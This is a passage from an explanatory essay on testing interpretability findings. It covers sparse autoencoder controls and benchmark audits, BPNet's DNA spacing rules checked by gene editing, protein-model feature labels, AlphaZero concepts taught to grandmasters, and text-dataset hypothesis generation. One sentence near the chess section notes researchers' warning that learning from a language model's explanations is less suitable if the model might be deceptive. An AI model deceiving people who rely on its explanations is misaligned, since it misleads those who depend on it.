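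On that layer the soft-frozen decoder did as well as the trained SAE, but its directions were not entirely random, because training could adjust them. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in Gemma's activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that turns the full 37 degrees can reach 0.6 with a target perpendicular to its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of pointing exactly at any given true feature, but its directions can still get much closer to one than a random direction typically would.

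They also tried stricter limits. Editing scores were 0.73 with a minimum similarity of 0.8, 0.71 with 0.9, and 0.68 with 0.95, which the researchers describe as largely stable. With the decoder's directions completely fixed, the score was roughly 0.55, barely better than doing nothing. This suggests that editing does depend on what the decoder learns, even if small adjustments are enough.

The probing result is harder to explain away, because even completely random directions came close. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a given concept by chance. The best one's score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has a feature for that concept.

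They also found that TopK's advantage on artificial data disappeared on Gemma, where its frozen versions scored nearly as well as the trained one. They took this as a sign that its earlier success was an artefact of the simple setup. But if the scores can't distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one, as they argue, TopK could have found better features on Gemma without scoring any higher.

At least one test distinguished trained dictionaries from one with a frozen random decoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, describes the test, which intervened on a model's activations for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

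### How reliable the scores are

The probing and editing tests come from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by rerunning the tests on the same SAE, following SAEs through training, and checking scores against artificial data with known features.

Scores varied when the single-feature probing test was rerun on one SAE, so two single scores would need to differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise. Using 113 datasets instead of five lowered the threshold to 0.004. Repeating the frozen-decoder comparison with the larger set would show much more clearly whether trained directions help.

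Two other SAEBench tests did much worse. One measures how well removing features corrects a biased classifier, such as one that has learned to associate doctors with men. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features of the artificial data, and it scored below 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs on this test. At some settings, scores on both tests fell as training continued. When Chanin compared SAEs that differed in only one design choice, just seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those measured reconstruction.

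The audit's results were more favorable for probing, whose scores generally rose with the true quality of the SAE on artificial data. This is a reason not to dismiss the test just because random directions do well on it. But the test stops distinguishing better SAEs from worse ones when scores are high. In one version, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

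Researchers can also check individual features by retraining the SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. Many features were stable, reappearing in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The automatic labels mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones.

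A feature that appears in only one run is a poor candidate for a discovery, but a stable feature may still be trivial, so testing for stability doesn't replace the random-weight control. Some of the stable features in GPT-2 respond to single words, and a random network's feature for "nature" might well reappear in every run too.

A feature can be real and stable but have little to do with the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examined the common practice of choosing features whose activations vary with a behaviour and then changing those features to control it. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised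 it to 0.403.

Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradient attribution correctly predicted the direction of the effect of removing a feature in 91–97% of cases. A line fitted to activations and outputs did so in 17–35%. This range looks worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. The fitted line used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no effect for features that were active only on earlier tokens.

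Goodfire chose its Pleiades features with the same kind of score, though that doesn't establish what the features mean.

### What a failed control implies

Suppose that 90% of features that reflect something a model learned get a high label score, and so do 88% of features that don't. If a feature had a 50% chance of reflecting learning before scoring, a high score raises that chance to about 50.6%. A high score therefore can't establish that the feature reflects learning, but it doesn't make the feature more likely to be an artefact either. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both make this point about their own results, which they describe as criticisms of how researchers evaluate SAEs.

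An earlier study cited by Heap and colleagues also provides direct evidence that SAEs can find learned structure. In that study, which used chess transcripts, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that results differ for language because its concepts are already sparse in the text, so a random network can pass them along, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

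In 2023, Anthropic also argued that a feature's effect on the model's output can't come from the data alone. An SAE is trained only on activations from one point in a network, without information about how later layers use them. If a feature activates on DNA sequences and also makes the model predict more DNA letters, its effect on the predictions depends on the later weights. Anthropic found such effects for its DNA, Arabic and base64 features. These tests still need a comparison with random directions, since some of the frozen baselines also produced successful edits.

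A random-weight control on Pleiades would probably reveal little about length itself, since a probe might well recover length from an untrained copy. The other test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed, which shuffles the labels, is more useful here. Prima Mente could assign the 81 diagnoses at random, retrain the classifier and repeat Goodfire's attribution analysis. If length-related features dominated again, their importance in the original analysis would reflect how Pleiades represents DNA more than it reflects Alzheimer's disease.

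## Spacing rules for DNA-binding proteins, tested by mutation

Randomising a network's weights or shuffling its labels can show whether a finding depends on what the network learned. Testing whether the finding also holds in living cells takes an experiment, which Goodfire's fragment-length result still lacks. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained a network called BPNet to predict where four proteins attach to mouse DNA. They worked out some of the rules it had learned, then edited the DNA of mouse cells to test whether those rules held.

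### Transcription factors and motifs

Transcription factors are proteins that help control which genes are active by attaching to DNA and turning nearby genes up or down. Each factor tends to bind a short sequence of DNA letters, called its motif, but a match to the motif is a poor predictor of where the factor will bind. *MEPP* (Delos Santos, Duttke and colleagues, 2022) analysed more than three million places in the mouse genome that match the motif of a factor called Nanog, whereas Avsec and colleagues found 56,459 regions where Nanog reproducibly bound.

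Neighbouring motifs may explain part of the difference, because one bound protein can help another bind. Biologists had long suspected that the distance between motifs matters, but genome-wide searches had rarely found clear rules.

BPNet models the binding of Nanog, Oct4, Sox2 and Klf4, proteins that help keep embryonic stem cells able to develop into any tissue. Its training data came from ChIP-nexus, an experiment in which an enzyme digests DNA from one end until it reaches a bound protein. Sequencing the remaining DNA shows where the enzyme stopped, to the nearest base (one DNA letter). BPNet takes a sequence of 1,000 bases and predicts how many stops occur at each base, for each protein and each DNA strand.

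The researchers collected 147,974 regions and set aside some chromosomes for testing. On those chromosomes, BPNet located strong binding about as accurately as a repeat of the laboratory experiment. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding in a region, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeat experiments.

### From single bases to spacing rules

Avsec and colleagues first used an attribution method called DeepLIFT. It takes the difference between BPNet's output for a real sequence x and its output for a blank reference r, and divides that difference among the bases:

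f(x) − f(r) = Σᵢ cᵢ

If the output is 5 for the real sequence and 1 for the blank one, the scores of the 1,000 bases add up to 4, and a single motif might account for 3 of that.

A black-box method could produce similar scores by changing the bases one at a time and recording the effect. With three alternative letters at each of 1,000 positions in 147,974 regions, that would take about 444 million runs. DeepLIFT scores all the bases in a region for one protein with a single backward pass through the network. Looking inside the model therefore saved a lot of computation at this step, but wasn't strictly necessary.

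The next tool, TF-MoDISco, collected short stretches with high scores, aligned them and grouped similar ones into 51 motifs. Eighteen were suspiciously long and mostly overlapped retrotransposons, DNA sequences that have copied themselves around the genome. The researchers chose 11 representative motifs from the other 33.

They summarised each motif both by how often each letter occurred at each position and by the letters' average attribution scores. On either side of the Nanog motif, A and T had high scores at regular intervals, although they were not unusually common there. The interval averaged 10.5 bases, give or take 0.3, which is about one turn of the DNA double helix, so bases that far apart face the same side of the molecule.

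To measure how one motif affects another, Avsec and colleagues inserted pairs of motifs into 128 random sequences at distances of up to 160 bases. They recorded the height of BPNet's predicted binding peak at motif A when the sequence contained A alone (h_A), B alone (h_B), both (h_AB) or neither (h_0), and calculated

effect of B on A = (h_AB − (h_B − h_0)) / h_A

The subtraction removes the binding that B alone causes at the same spot. If the four heights are 10, 4, 18 and 1, the effect is (18 − (4 − 1)) / 10 = 1.5, so B increases binding at A by half.

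Predicted Nanog binding rose when another Nanog motif or a Sox2 motif was nearby. The increase was greatest at distances under 35 bases and varied periodically with distance, again following the turns of the helix. A Nanog motif did not increase predicted Sox2 binding. The combined Oct4-Sox2 motif increased predicted binding of Sox2, Nanog and, to a lesser extent, Klf4 at distances of up to about 150 bases, but their motifs did little to increase binding at the Oct4-Sox2 motif. This fits earlier evidence that Oct4 and Sox2 open up tightly packed DNA so that other proteins can reach it. Five models trained on different parts of the data gave the same patterns.

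These simulations are good evidence that spacing affects BPNet's output, because the researchers changed the spacing and the output changed with it. They are also a black-box test, since they use only the model's inputs and outputs. The attribution scores gave the first sign of the Nanog period, and changing the inputs showed that BPNet responds to it.

### The edited cells

For the laboratory test, Avsec and colleagues chose one region on mouse chromosome 10 with a Sox2 motif, a Nanog motif and periodic Nanog binding. They used CRISPR gene editing to change two bases in one motif or the other, made three separate cell lines for each mutation, and repeated the ChIP-nexus experiment.

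| Edited motif | Effect on Sox2 binding | Effect on Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 (TTG changed to AGG) | Lost at the motif | Almost gone near the edit, reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog (TGA changed to GGC) | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif, reduced nearby |

All of this matched BPNet's predictions, and binding at known control sites elsewhere in the genome didn't change. A protein would be expected to stop binding when its own motif is damaged, but confirming this for Nanog was useful because earlier studies had disagreed about its motif. The effects of each edit on the other protein are more informative, because Sox2 and Nanog could have helped each other, Nanog could have helped Sox2 but not the reverse, or the two could have not interacted at all. BPNet predicted that Sox2 helps Nanog but not the reverse, and the experiment found the same in cells.

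The experiment covers only one region, which the researchers picked because it showed the pattern. Damaging a motif also doesn't test the 10.5-base period, since neither edit changed the distance between the motifs, which are about 120 bases apart. A direct test would start with two motifs at a favourable distance and insert five bases between them, turning one motif to roughly the opposite side of the helix. Nanog binding should fall, then mostly recover when the insertion is increased to ten or eleven bases.

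### What a simpler analysis would have shown

The conventional approach is to search bound regions for sequences that occur more often than chance would predict, then scan the genome for matches. Avsec and colleagues compared BPNet with two such programs, MEME and HOMER. On the test chromosomes, more of BPNet's motif sites showed binding, with the largest advantage for the short Nanog motif. BPNet also did better on data from another laboratory, which had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells and recorded where the DNA became less accessible. The 10.5-base period did not appear in the distances between Nanog sites found by the conventional methods.

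This comparison doesn't quite meet the requirement that both sides get the same data. The conventional programs looked for common sequences in bound regions, while BPNet also learned from the amount of binding at every base. A fairer baseline would use binding strength too.

Someone who knows to look for the period can see it in the measured binding. Avsec and colleagues plotted the ChIP-nexus signal at pairs of Nanog motifs against the distance between them, and average binding rose and fell with the turns of the helix. BPNet's attribution scores had helped choose the sites, so the plot isn't completely independent of the model. Delos Santos and colleagues later removed this dependence by locating Nanog motifs with ordinary sequence matching. They calculated, at each distance from those motifs, how strongly the presence of a Sox2 motif correlated with Nanog binding. They found a period of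 about 10 bases without any neural network, using ordinary ChIP-seq, an older and less precise way to measure binding.

This shows that the sceptic's plot exists, but whoever draws it has to choose the right quantity to plot. Delos Santos and colleagues found the period harder to see when they counted Sox2 motifs at each distance. Ranking distances by how common they are would be even worse. Avsec and colleagues found that 83% of the top 1% most common spacings came from one class of retrotransposons, which repeat the same spacing because they are copies of each other.

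Delos Santos and colleagues already knew about BPNet's result, so their analysis shows only that the period is visible afterwards. *A Biophysical Model for Analysis of Transcription Factor Interaction* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2009) is better evidence on whether anyone would have found it beforehand. Twelve years before BPNet, they fitted a much simpler model, based on the physics of binding, to ChIP-seq data on 12 transcription factors in mouse stem cells. They tested whether interactions between factors varied with a period of 10 to 12 bases. Adding the period made the predictions worse in all five pairs they examined.

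The five pairs included Nanog with a factor called Esrrb, and Sox2 with Oct4, but not Nanog with itself or with Sox2. The researchers had the right hypothesis and the right cells but tested Nanog with the wrong partner, even though Sox2 was Nanog's most significant partner elsewhere in their results. Twelve factors form only 78 pairs, counting each factor paired with itself, so there were not too many to test. Nobody knows whether the 2009 data were good enough to reveal the period in the right pair.

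The same study weakens the claim that BPNet discovered the direction of the interaction. Sox2 motifs significantly improved predictions of Nanog binding, while Nanog was not among the significant partners for Sox2. He and colleagues didn't present this as a one-way rule, and the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove there is none. Still, a simpler method had already suggested the finding that the mutations confirmed most clearly. The more original finding, the period, rests on binding data from two research groups and hasn't been tested directly by mutation.

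BPNet is nevertheless a better example of discovery than Pleiades, because people had looked for this kind of pattern in these cells and missed it. Better data can't fully explain the result, since a version of BPNet trained on ordinary ChIP-seq also recovered the period, while a version with a single layer did not. BPNet therefore detected the pattern mainly because it could take distant bases into account, and the interpretability tools made the pattern readable.

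### Later uses of BPNet

*Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* later applied BPNet to other factors, in the stem cells that form the placenta. BPNet's successor, *ChromBPNet*, predicts which stretches of DNA are accessible, rather than where a particular protein binds. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* applied both models to mouse stem cells. ChromBPNet recovered the expected motifs for Oct4, Sox2, Klf4 and one other factor but not for Nanog, which fits the idea that Nanog mostly binds where other proteins have already opened the DNA.

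*MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* also used simulated insertions. Researchers trained one BPNet model on normal immune cells and another on cells without the gene MORC3, then inserted between 1 and 35 copies of a motif. Only the model of normal cells predicted that large clusters of the motif make DNA less accessible, which suggests that MORC3 causes this effect.

### Missing labels and unknown mechanisms in proteins

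SAEs have produced many biological proposals of a different kind. Protein language models learn to predict amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from the rest of the sequence. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on one such model, ESM-2, and found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched biological concepts that were already known, such as the places where a protein binds other molecules.

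Feature 939 activated strongly on a protein that lacked a particular label in Swiss-Prot, a database that experts annotate by hand. Every other protein that strongly activated the feature had the label, so its absence may be an oversight. Biologists normally fill such gaps with BLAST, a program that finds similar sequences whose function is already known. Reviewers on PREreview asked whether BLAST would have suggested the same label, and whether TrEMBL, a database of automatic annotations, already had it.

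If BLAST gives the same label, the feature could still save time. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, proposed an annotation system whose search time stays constant as the database grows. But a faster search would not show that the feature had found anything new. The best evidence of discovery would come from proteins for which BLAST finds nothing useful.

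*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found features that help predict a protein's properties but match no known function, and suggested that they reflect unknown mechanisms. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) used features from a newer model, ESMC, to identify the type of reaction that an enzyme carries out. This was correct 78.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for counts of three-letter combinations, a weaker baseline than BLAST. It also lists 169,859 uncharacterised proteins as candidate enzymes.

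No experiment designed to test these proposals appears to have confirmed any of them so far. The closest case is TMEM65, a human protein linked to mitochondrial disease. Sal Candido, a vice president at the research institute Biohub, told Benchling's *Behind the Model* that Biohub's protein atlas, which is based on ESMC, places TMEM65 near proteins that carry ions across membranes. He said recent experiments have since confirmed the connection by showing that TMEM65 exchanges sodium for calcium. The agreement is encouraging, but Candido doesn't describe those experiments as tests of the link found in the atlas.

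Biohub also has many laboratory results of another kind. Biohub (2026) reports that, depending on the target, 36–88% of the small proteins it designed to bind five disease-related targets did so. These results support the models' predictions about structure and binding, but they don't test the labels on SAE features. *RumiFold* (2026), which trains SAEs on a model that folds proteins, states that its feature labels are descriptions, not causal tests. Its scoring also counts a missing Swiss-Prot label as a negative, so a feature that correctly identifies an overlooked protein scores lower until someone confirms the protein's function and updates the database.

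Laboratories can test a model's proposals about unknown proteins. *Protein and genomic language models chart a vast landscape of antiphage defenses* adapted ESM-2 to predict which bacterial proteins defend against viruses, and trained a second model to make the same prediction from neighbouring genes. Experiments confirmed six defence systems containing proteins that nobody had previously linked to defence. The study used the models only as predictors, without SAEs.

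## New chess concepts taught to grandmasters

People can also test a tool's discovery by trying to learn from it. If a network has learned something about chess that no human knows, and a tool extracts it, strong players should be able to study it and then find better moves. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DeepMind's program AlphaZero and four of the world's best players.

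AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so no dataset of human games contains what it learned. But its own games are also data, and anyone can study them without examining the network. The sceptic's baseline is therefore to study those games, which people had already done with some success. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) mentions a pattern that chess masters described in a 2019 book. When the opposing king has castled kingside, AlphaZero often pushes its rook's pawn to h6 to restrict the king.

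*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already know.

### From lines of play to a direction

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and represent it as a direction in the network's activations. For a given position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and a worse line that it had also considered. They then looked for a direction v that scores the better line at least as high at every step:

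minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activation t moves into the better line, and zₜ⁻ is its counterpart in the worse line. The product v · z multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If the two activations are (2, 1, 5) and (1, 3, 5), the direction (1, 0, 0) scores the better line 2 and the worse line 1. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it pushes most of those entries to zero. A further rule, such as a minimum gap between the scores, has to exclude the all-zero direction, which would otherwise satisfy the conditions trivially.

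The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. They also added worse lines of play that branch off a few moves later, to rule out directions that fit by chance. The problem is convex, so a computer can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

Finding such a direction is weak evidence of a concept. One of the layers Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 numbers, far more than the conditions a single position is likely to supply, so some direction will nearly always fit those conditions. They accept that many of their candidate concepts were already known or applied to only one position. The case for the rest depends on how they filtered the candidates.

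### Teachable and new

To focus on advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where AlphaZero and an earlier version of it chose different moves. The earlier version was rated 75 Elo points lower, so the later one would be expected to score about 61% against it.

The researchers first filtered the candidates by whether another network could learn the concept. For each candidate, they collected other positions in which the same direction separated the better line from the worse one. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that picked the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the positions and tested it on the others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

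In a control, students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved significantly less than those trained on a concept's positions. Both groups learned from AlphaZero's moves, so using activations to help choose the positions seems to have improved the training.

But the students had been chosen because they got most of the concept positions wrong, so training on each of those positions was likely to correct a mistake, while a random position might show a move the student would have played anyway. The students trained on concept positions also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did, so part of the benefit was general. A stricter control would train students on random positions that they also got wrong.

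The second filter measured novelty against human play. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero, took the k main directions in the activations, h₁ to hₖ, and did the same for AlphaZero's own games, a₁ to aₖ. They then measured how badly each set reconstructed the concept:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Each minimum is the error left after choosing the best weights, β or γ. If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.25, the novelty is 0.05. A concept passed the novelty test only if its novelty was positive for every k tested. The test removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

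Like Ludwig and Mullainathan's list of known facial traits, this gives novelty a definite standard of comparison, but a fairly lenient one. Any positive difference counts, however small, and the candidates came from AlphaZero's games, which probably biases the comparison towards those games. Human games also leave out ideas that players know from analysis but rarely get to use.

The researchers also looked for broader evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something new by counting the independent directions that each set of games occupied. In layer 19 of AlphaZero's network, its own games occupied 8,269 directions and human games occupied 7,857. The counts for the raw board positions were nearly equal (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans), which the researchers took as evidence that AlphaZero's games weren't simply more varied. That check could miss a lot of variety, because the same pieces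 on the same squares can appear in more unusual combinations without raising the count.

### A bishop takes a detour

In one puzzle, White has to find a square for a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. This is the same position the grandmaster's move would have reached, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

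The difference matters several moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black then moves a knight out of the way of a bishop, which now attacks the queen. White takes the knight, lets the bishop capture the queen and then captures the bishop. White has given up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for two pieces worth six together. White stands better with Black's pawn on h6, where the king behind it is vulnerable, but is losing with the pawn still on h7.

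Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness is an old idea, but they think the way AlphaZero combines and applies such ideas is new. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, offers a simpler explanation, which is that people often know the relevant idea but miss a critical move in the variations. The grandmaster may therefore have known the concept but lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate.

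The concept is also hard to describe. In another puzzle from the same set, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers concede that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. They found links between the direction and known concepts such as gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links fall well short of a rule. Anyone can test a claim about fragment length on new blood samples, whereas the only way to test this concept is to see whether people who study the example puzzles get better at new ones.

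### The grandmasters' scores

The Lichess post names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous. Each player worked on three or four concepts, different from those given to the others, in three phases:

1. The player solved about four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
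3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers didn't tell the players which concept each puzzle belonged to, and they randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. The players had a fixed amount of time to learn the ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
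| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, though nearly half of the total gain came from the first player. The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". For the concept behind the bishop detour, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

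The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper reports. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which would place it seven standard errors above zero. But players solve whole puzzles, so each change in score must be a whole number, and the least spread-out set of changes that fits these results has a standard error of about 0.32. The average is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That still suggests a real improvement, but a test that only compares the number of gains with the number of losses gives p = 0.11.

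Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. They also note that the puzzles vary in difficulty. Random allocation prevents a systematic bias towards easier puzzles in the final test, but with four puzzles per concept, luck could still affect the results quite a lot.

### Practice without a concept

A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. Every player studied the solutions, so we can't tell how much they would have improved without doing so. They might have become used to this kind of puzzle, or learned only that the natural move is usually wrong.

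Suppose a player always chooses the natural move and is right in a quarter of the puzzles. In the rest, the answer is one of two less obvious moves. If the player learns only to reject the natural move and guesses between the other two, the expected score rises to 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%. That gain of 12.5 percentage points would be more than half of the observed improvement, without the player learning any new concept.

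Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas and are arguably less influenced by such a hint than weaker players. That is plausible, but the same players missed three-quarters of the first set, so a hint about where to look could still have helped them.

A different design could have shown, without more grandmasters, whether the players had learned particular concepts or had improved through practice or a general hint. Each player could have taken tests on six concepts but studied the solutions for only three. Practice or a general hint would raise scores about equally on all six, while learning particular concepts would raise them more on the three studied.

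Some teaching experiments do have suitable controls. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) taught chess tactics by recommending moves with a useful explanation, a placebo explanation or no explanation. The placebo helps separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) compared people who received machine-learned rules for simple two-person games with people who learned on their own. Rules that fitted human mental limits helped, but people given other rules did significantly worse than those who learned on their own.

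### Whether the activations were needed

A control group would show whether the grandmasters learned the concepts, but not whether teaching them required looking inside AlphaZero. In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard that addresses this more directly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that Michie called machine learning "ultra-strong" only if it improves people's performance beyond what they could achieve by studying the data alone. In a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and others, people couldn't reliably work out a rule from examples, but could apply it once they had a definition that a machine had learned.

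The grandmaster study can't meet the usual form of Michie's standard, because the players received no definition. They studied positions and AlphaZero's moves, which are data. The activations only helped to choose and group the positions. The useful comparison is therefore between puzzles chosen using activations and puzzles chosen by a strong coach who had read AlphaZero's games and analysed them with an ordinary engine. Schut and colleagues don't make this comparison with people. Their closest test used student networks, but it compared the chosen positions with random ones, and a good coach should easily choose better positions than that.

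People seem to learn from game-playing programs without seeing their activations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and others in which Go players improved after superhuman programs introduced unconventional moves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the outcomes of fights in different parts of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence peaked in 2016–2019, after AlphaGo defeated a top professional, and stayed high. However, the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo can't explain all of it. Neither result shows how quickly a player could learn one particular idea this way, and a well-chosen set of puzzles might make that learning faster.

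Press and Golubev come closer to providing the missing baseline. Their method, BinProp, also contrasts better and worse lines of play, but uses only board positions and an engine's evaluations. A language model writes short programs that each test for one property, such as whether the player to move is ahead in material. That property holds in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones. BinProp keeps properties that are more common in winning positions, then selects those that best distinguish positions after a good move from those after a weaker one.

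The researchers tested these explanations on positions the language model had not seen, including some that closely resembled the good positions but no longer had the advantage. The score was the lowest of the accuracies on the three kinds of position. BinProp's best average score was 0.30, compared with 0.03 when the same language model proposed explanations directly. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations in 60% of their choices, but the interval of 48.5% to 70.9% includes 50%, which would mean no preference.

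BinProp finds reusable chess ideas without using activations, but many are familiar, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. Nobody has tested whether these ideas would improve a grandmaster's play. Because the scores are low, there could also be many ideas that short programs fail to capture and activations might reveal.

Schut and colleagues published the puzzles from their experiment, so the two approaches could be compared on the same positions. If BinProp found a simple property that distinguished one concept's puzzles from the others, researchers could describe that concept without AlphaZero's activations. If neither BinProp nor a coach could tell the puzzle groups apart, but players still improved most on the groups they had studied, the activations would have provided information that was very hard to get from the games.

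### Later work

No published study appears to have repeated the grandmaster experiment with a control group. Researchers have instead continued to study the inner workings of chess networks. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applied SAEs to better and worse lines of play, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) tried to follow the computation behind a network's moves. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) identified human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of another strong chess network, but only 50–65% in deeper layers. This fits the idea that such networks use unfamiliar concepts, but a probe's failure to find a human concept doesn't show what the network uses instead.

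Others have tried to teach through language. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) combines an engine with a language model to describe the important branches of a plan, and reports that human players found the descriptions useful. However, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compares people who learned a strategy on their own with people who received machine-generated or expert-written explanations, and concludes that the machine-generated ones were not yet good enough for teaching.

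Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, has since suggested with Hewitt and other colleagues that people could learn superhuman concepts by talking with a language model that adapts its explanations to them (*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, 2025). This approach would rely on the model's cooperation instead of its activations, and they warn that it is less suitable when the model might be deceptive.

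## Patterns and errors found in text datasets

Researchers can use a language model to study texts that have nothing to do with the model itself. They run headlines, speeches or chatbot responses through it, then use an SAE to list the concepts in each text. The resulting claims are about the data, so looking inside the network is itself a way to inspect the dataset. A sceptic can still ask whether word counts, an ordinary classifier or a language model reading samples would have found the same patterns with less work.

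### From activations to tested hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a method that takes texts with known outcomes, such as headlines and their click rates, and looks for concepts that predict those outcomes.

1. An embedding model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers.
2. An SAE trained on these lists picks out a few features for each text.
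3. A regression that drops weak predictors selects the features that best predict the outcome.
4. A language model reads ten texts that activate a selected feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then describes the difference, for example "mentions being surprised or shocked".
5. A language model marks which held-out texts fit that description, and the researchers test whether the marks predict the outcome.

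The last step doesn't use activations, so a feature with a misleading label can fail the test. This protection is useful because features from random networks easily get high label scores.

Movva, Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictive power an inaccurate label can lose. They define a separation score S as the difference in average outcome between texts that have something and texts that lack it. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1,

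S(label) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − m) / q

Here m measures how well the label matches the feature. It is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature or the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label, whichever is smaller. Similarly, q is the share of all texts that don't fit the label or the share that don't activate the feature, whichever is smaller. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of headlines and has a separation score of 0.30. If m is 0.9, the label's score is at least 0.30 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.19. If m is 0.75, the guaranteed score falls to 0.02. The largest score for any headline hypothesis was 0.26, so the guarantee is rarely useful in practice, and the held-out test matters more.

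### Headlines, reviews and speeches

The researchers tried HypotheSAEs on three real datasets. One contained pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on the same article, showing each visitor one at random. The training data for the other two were 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews with star ratings and 114,000 speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07, labelled by party.

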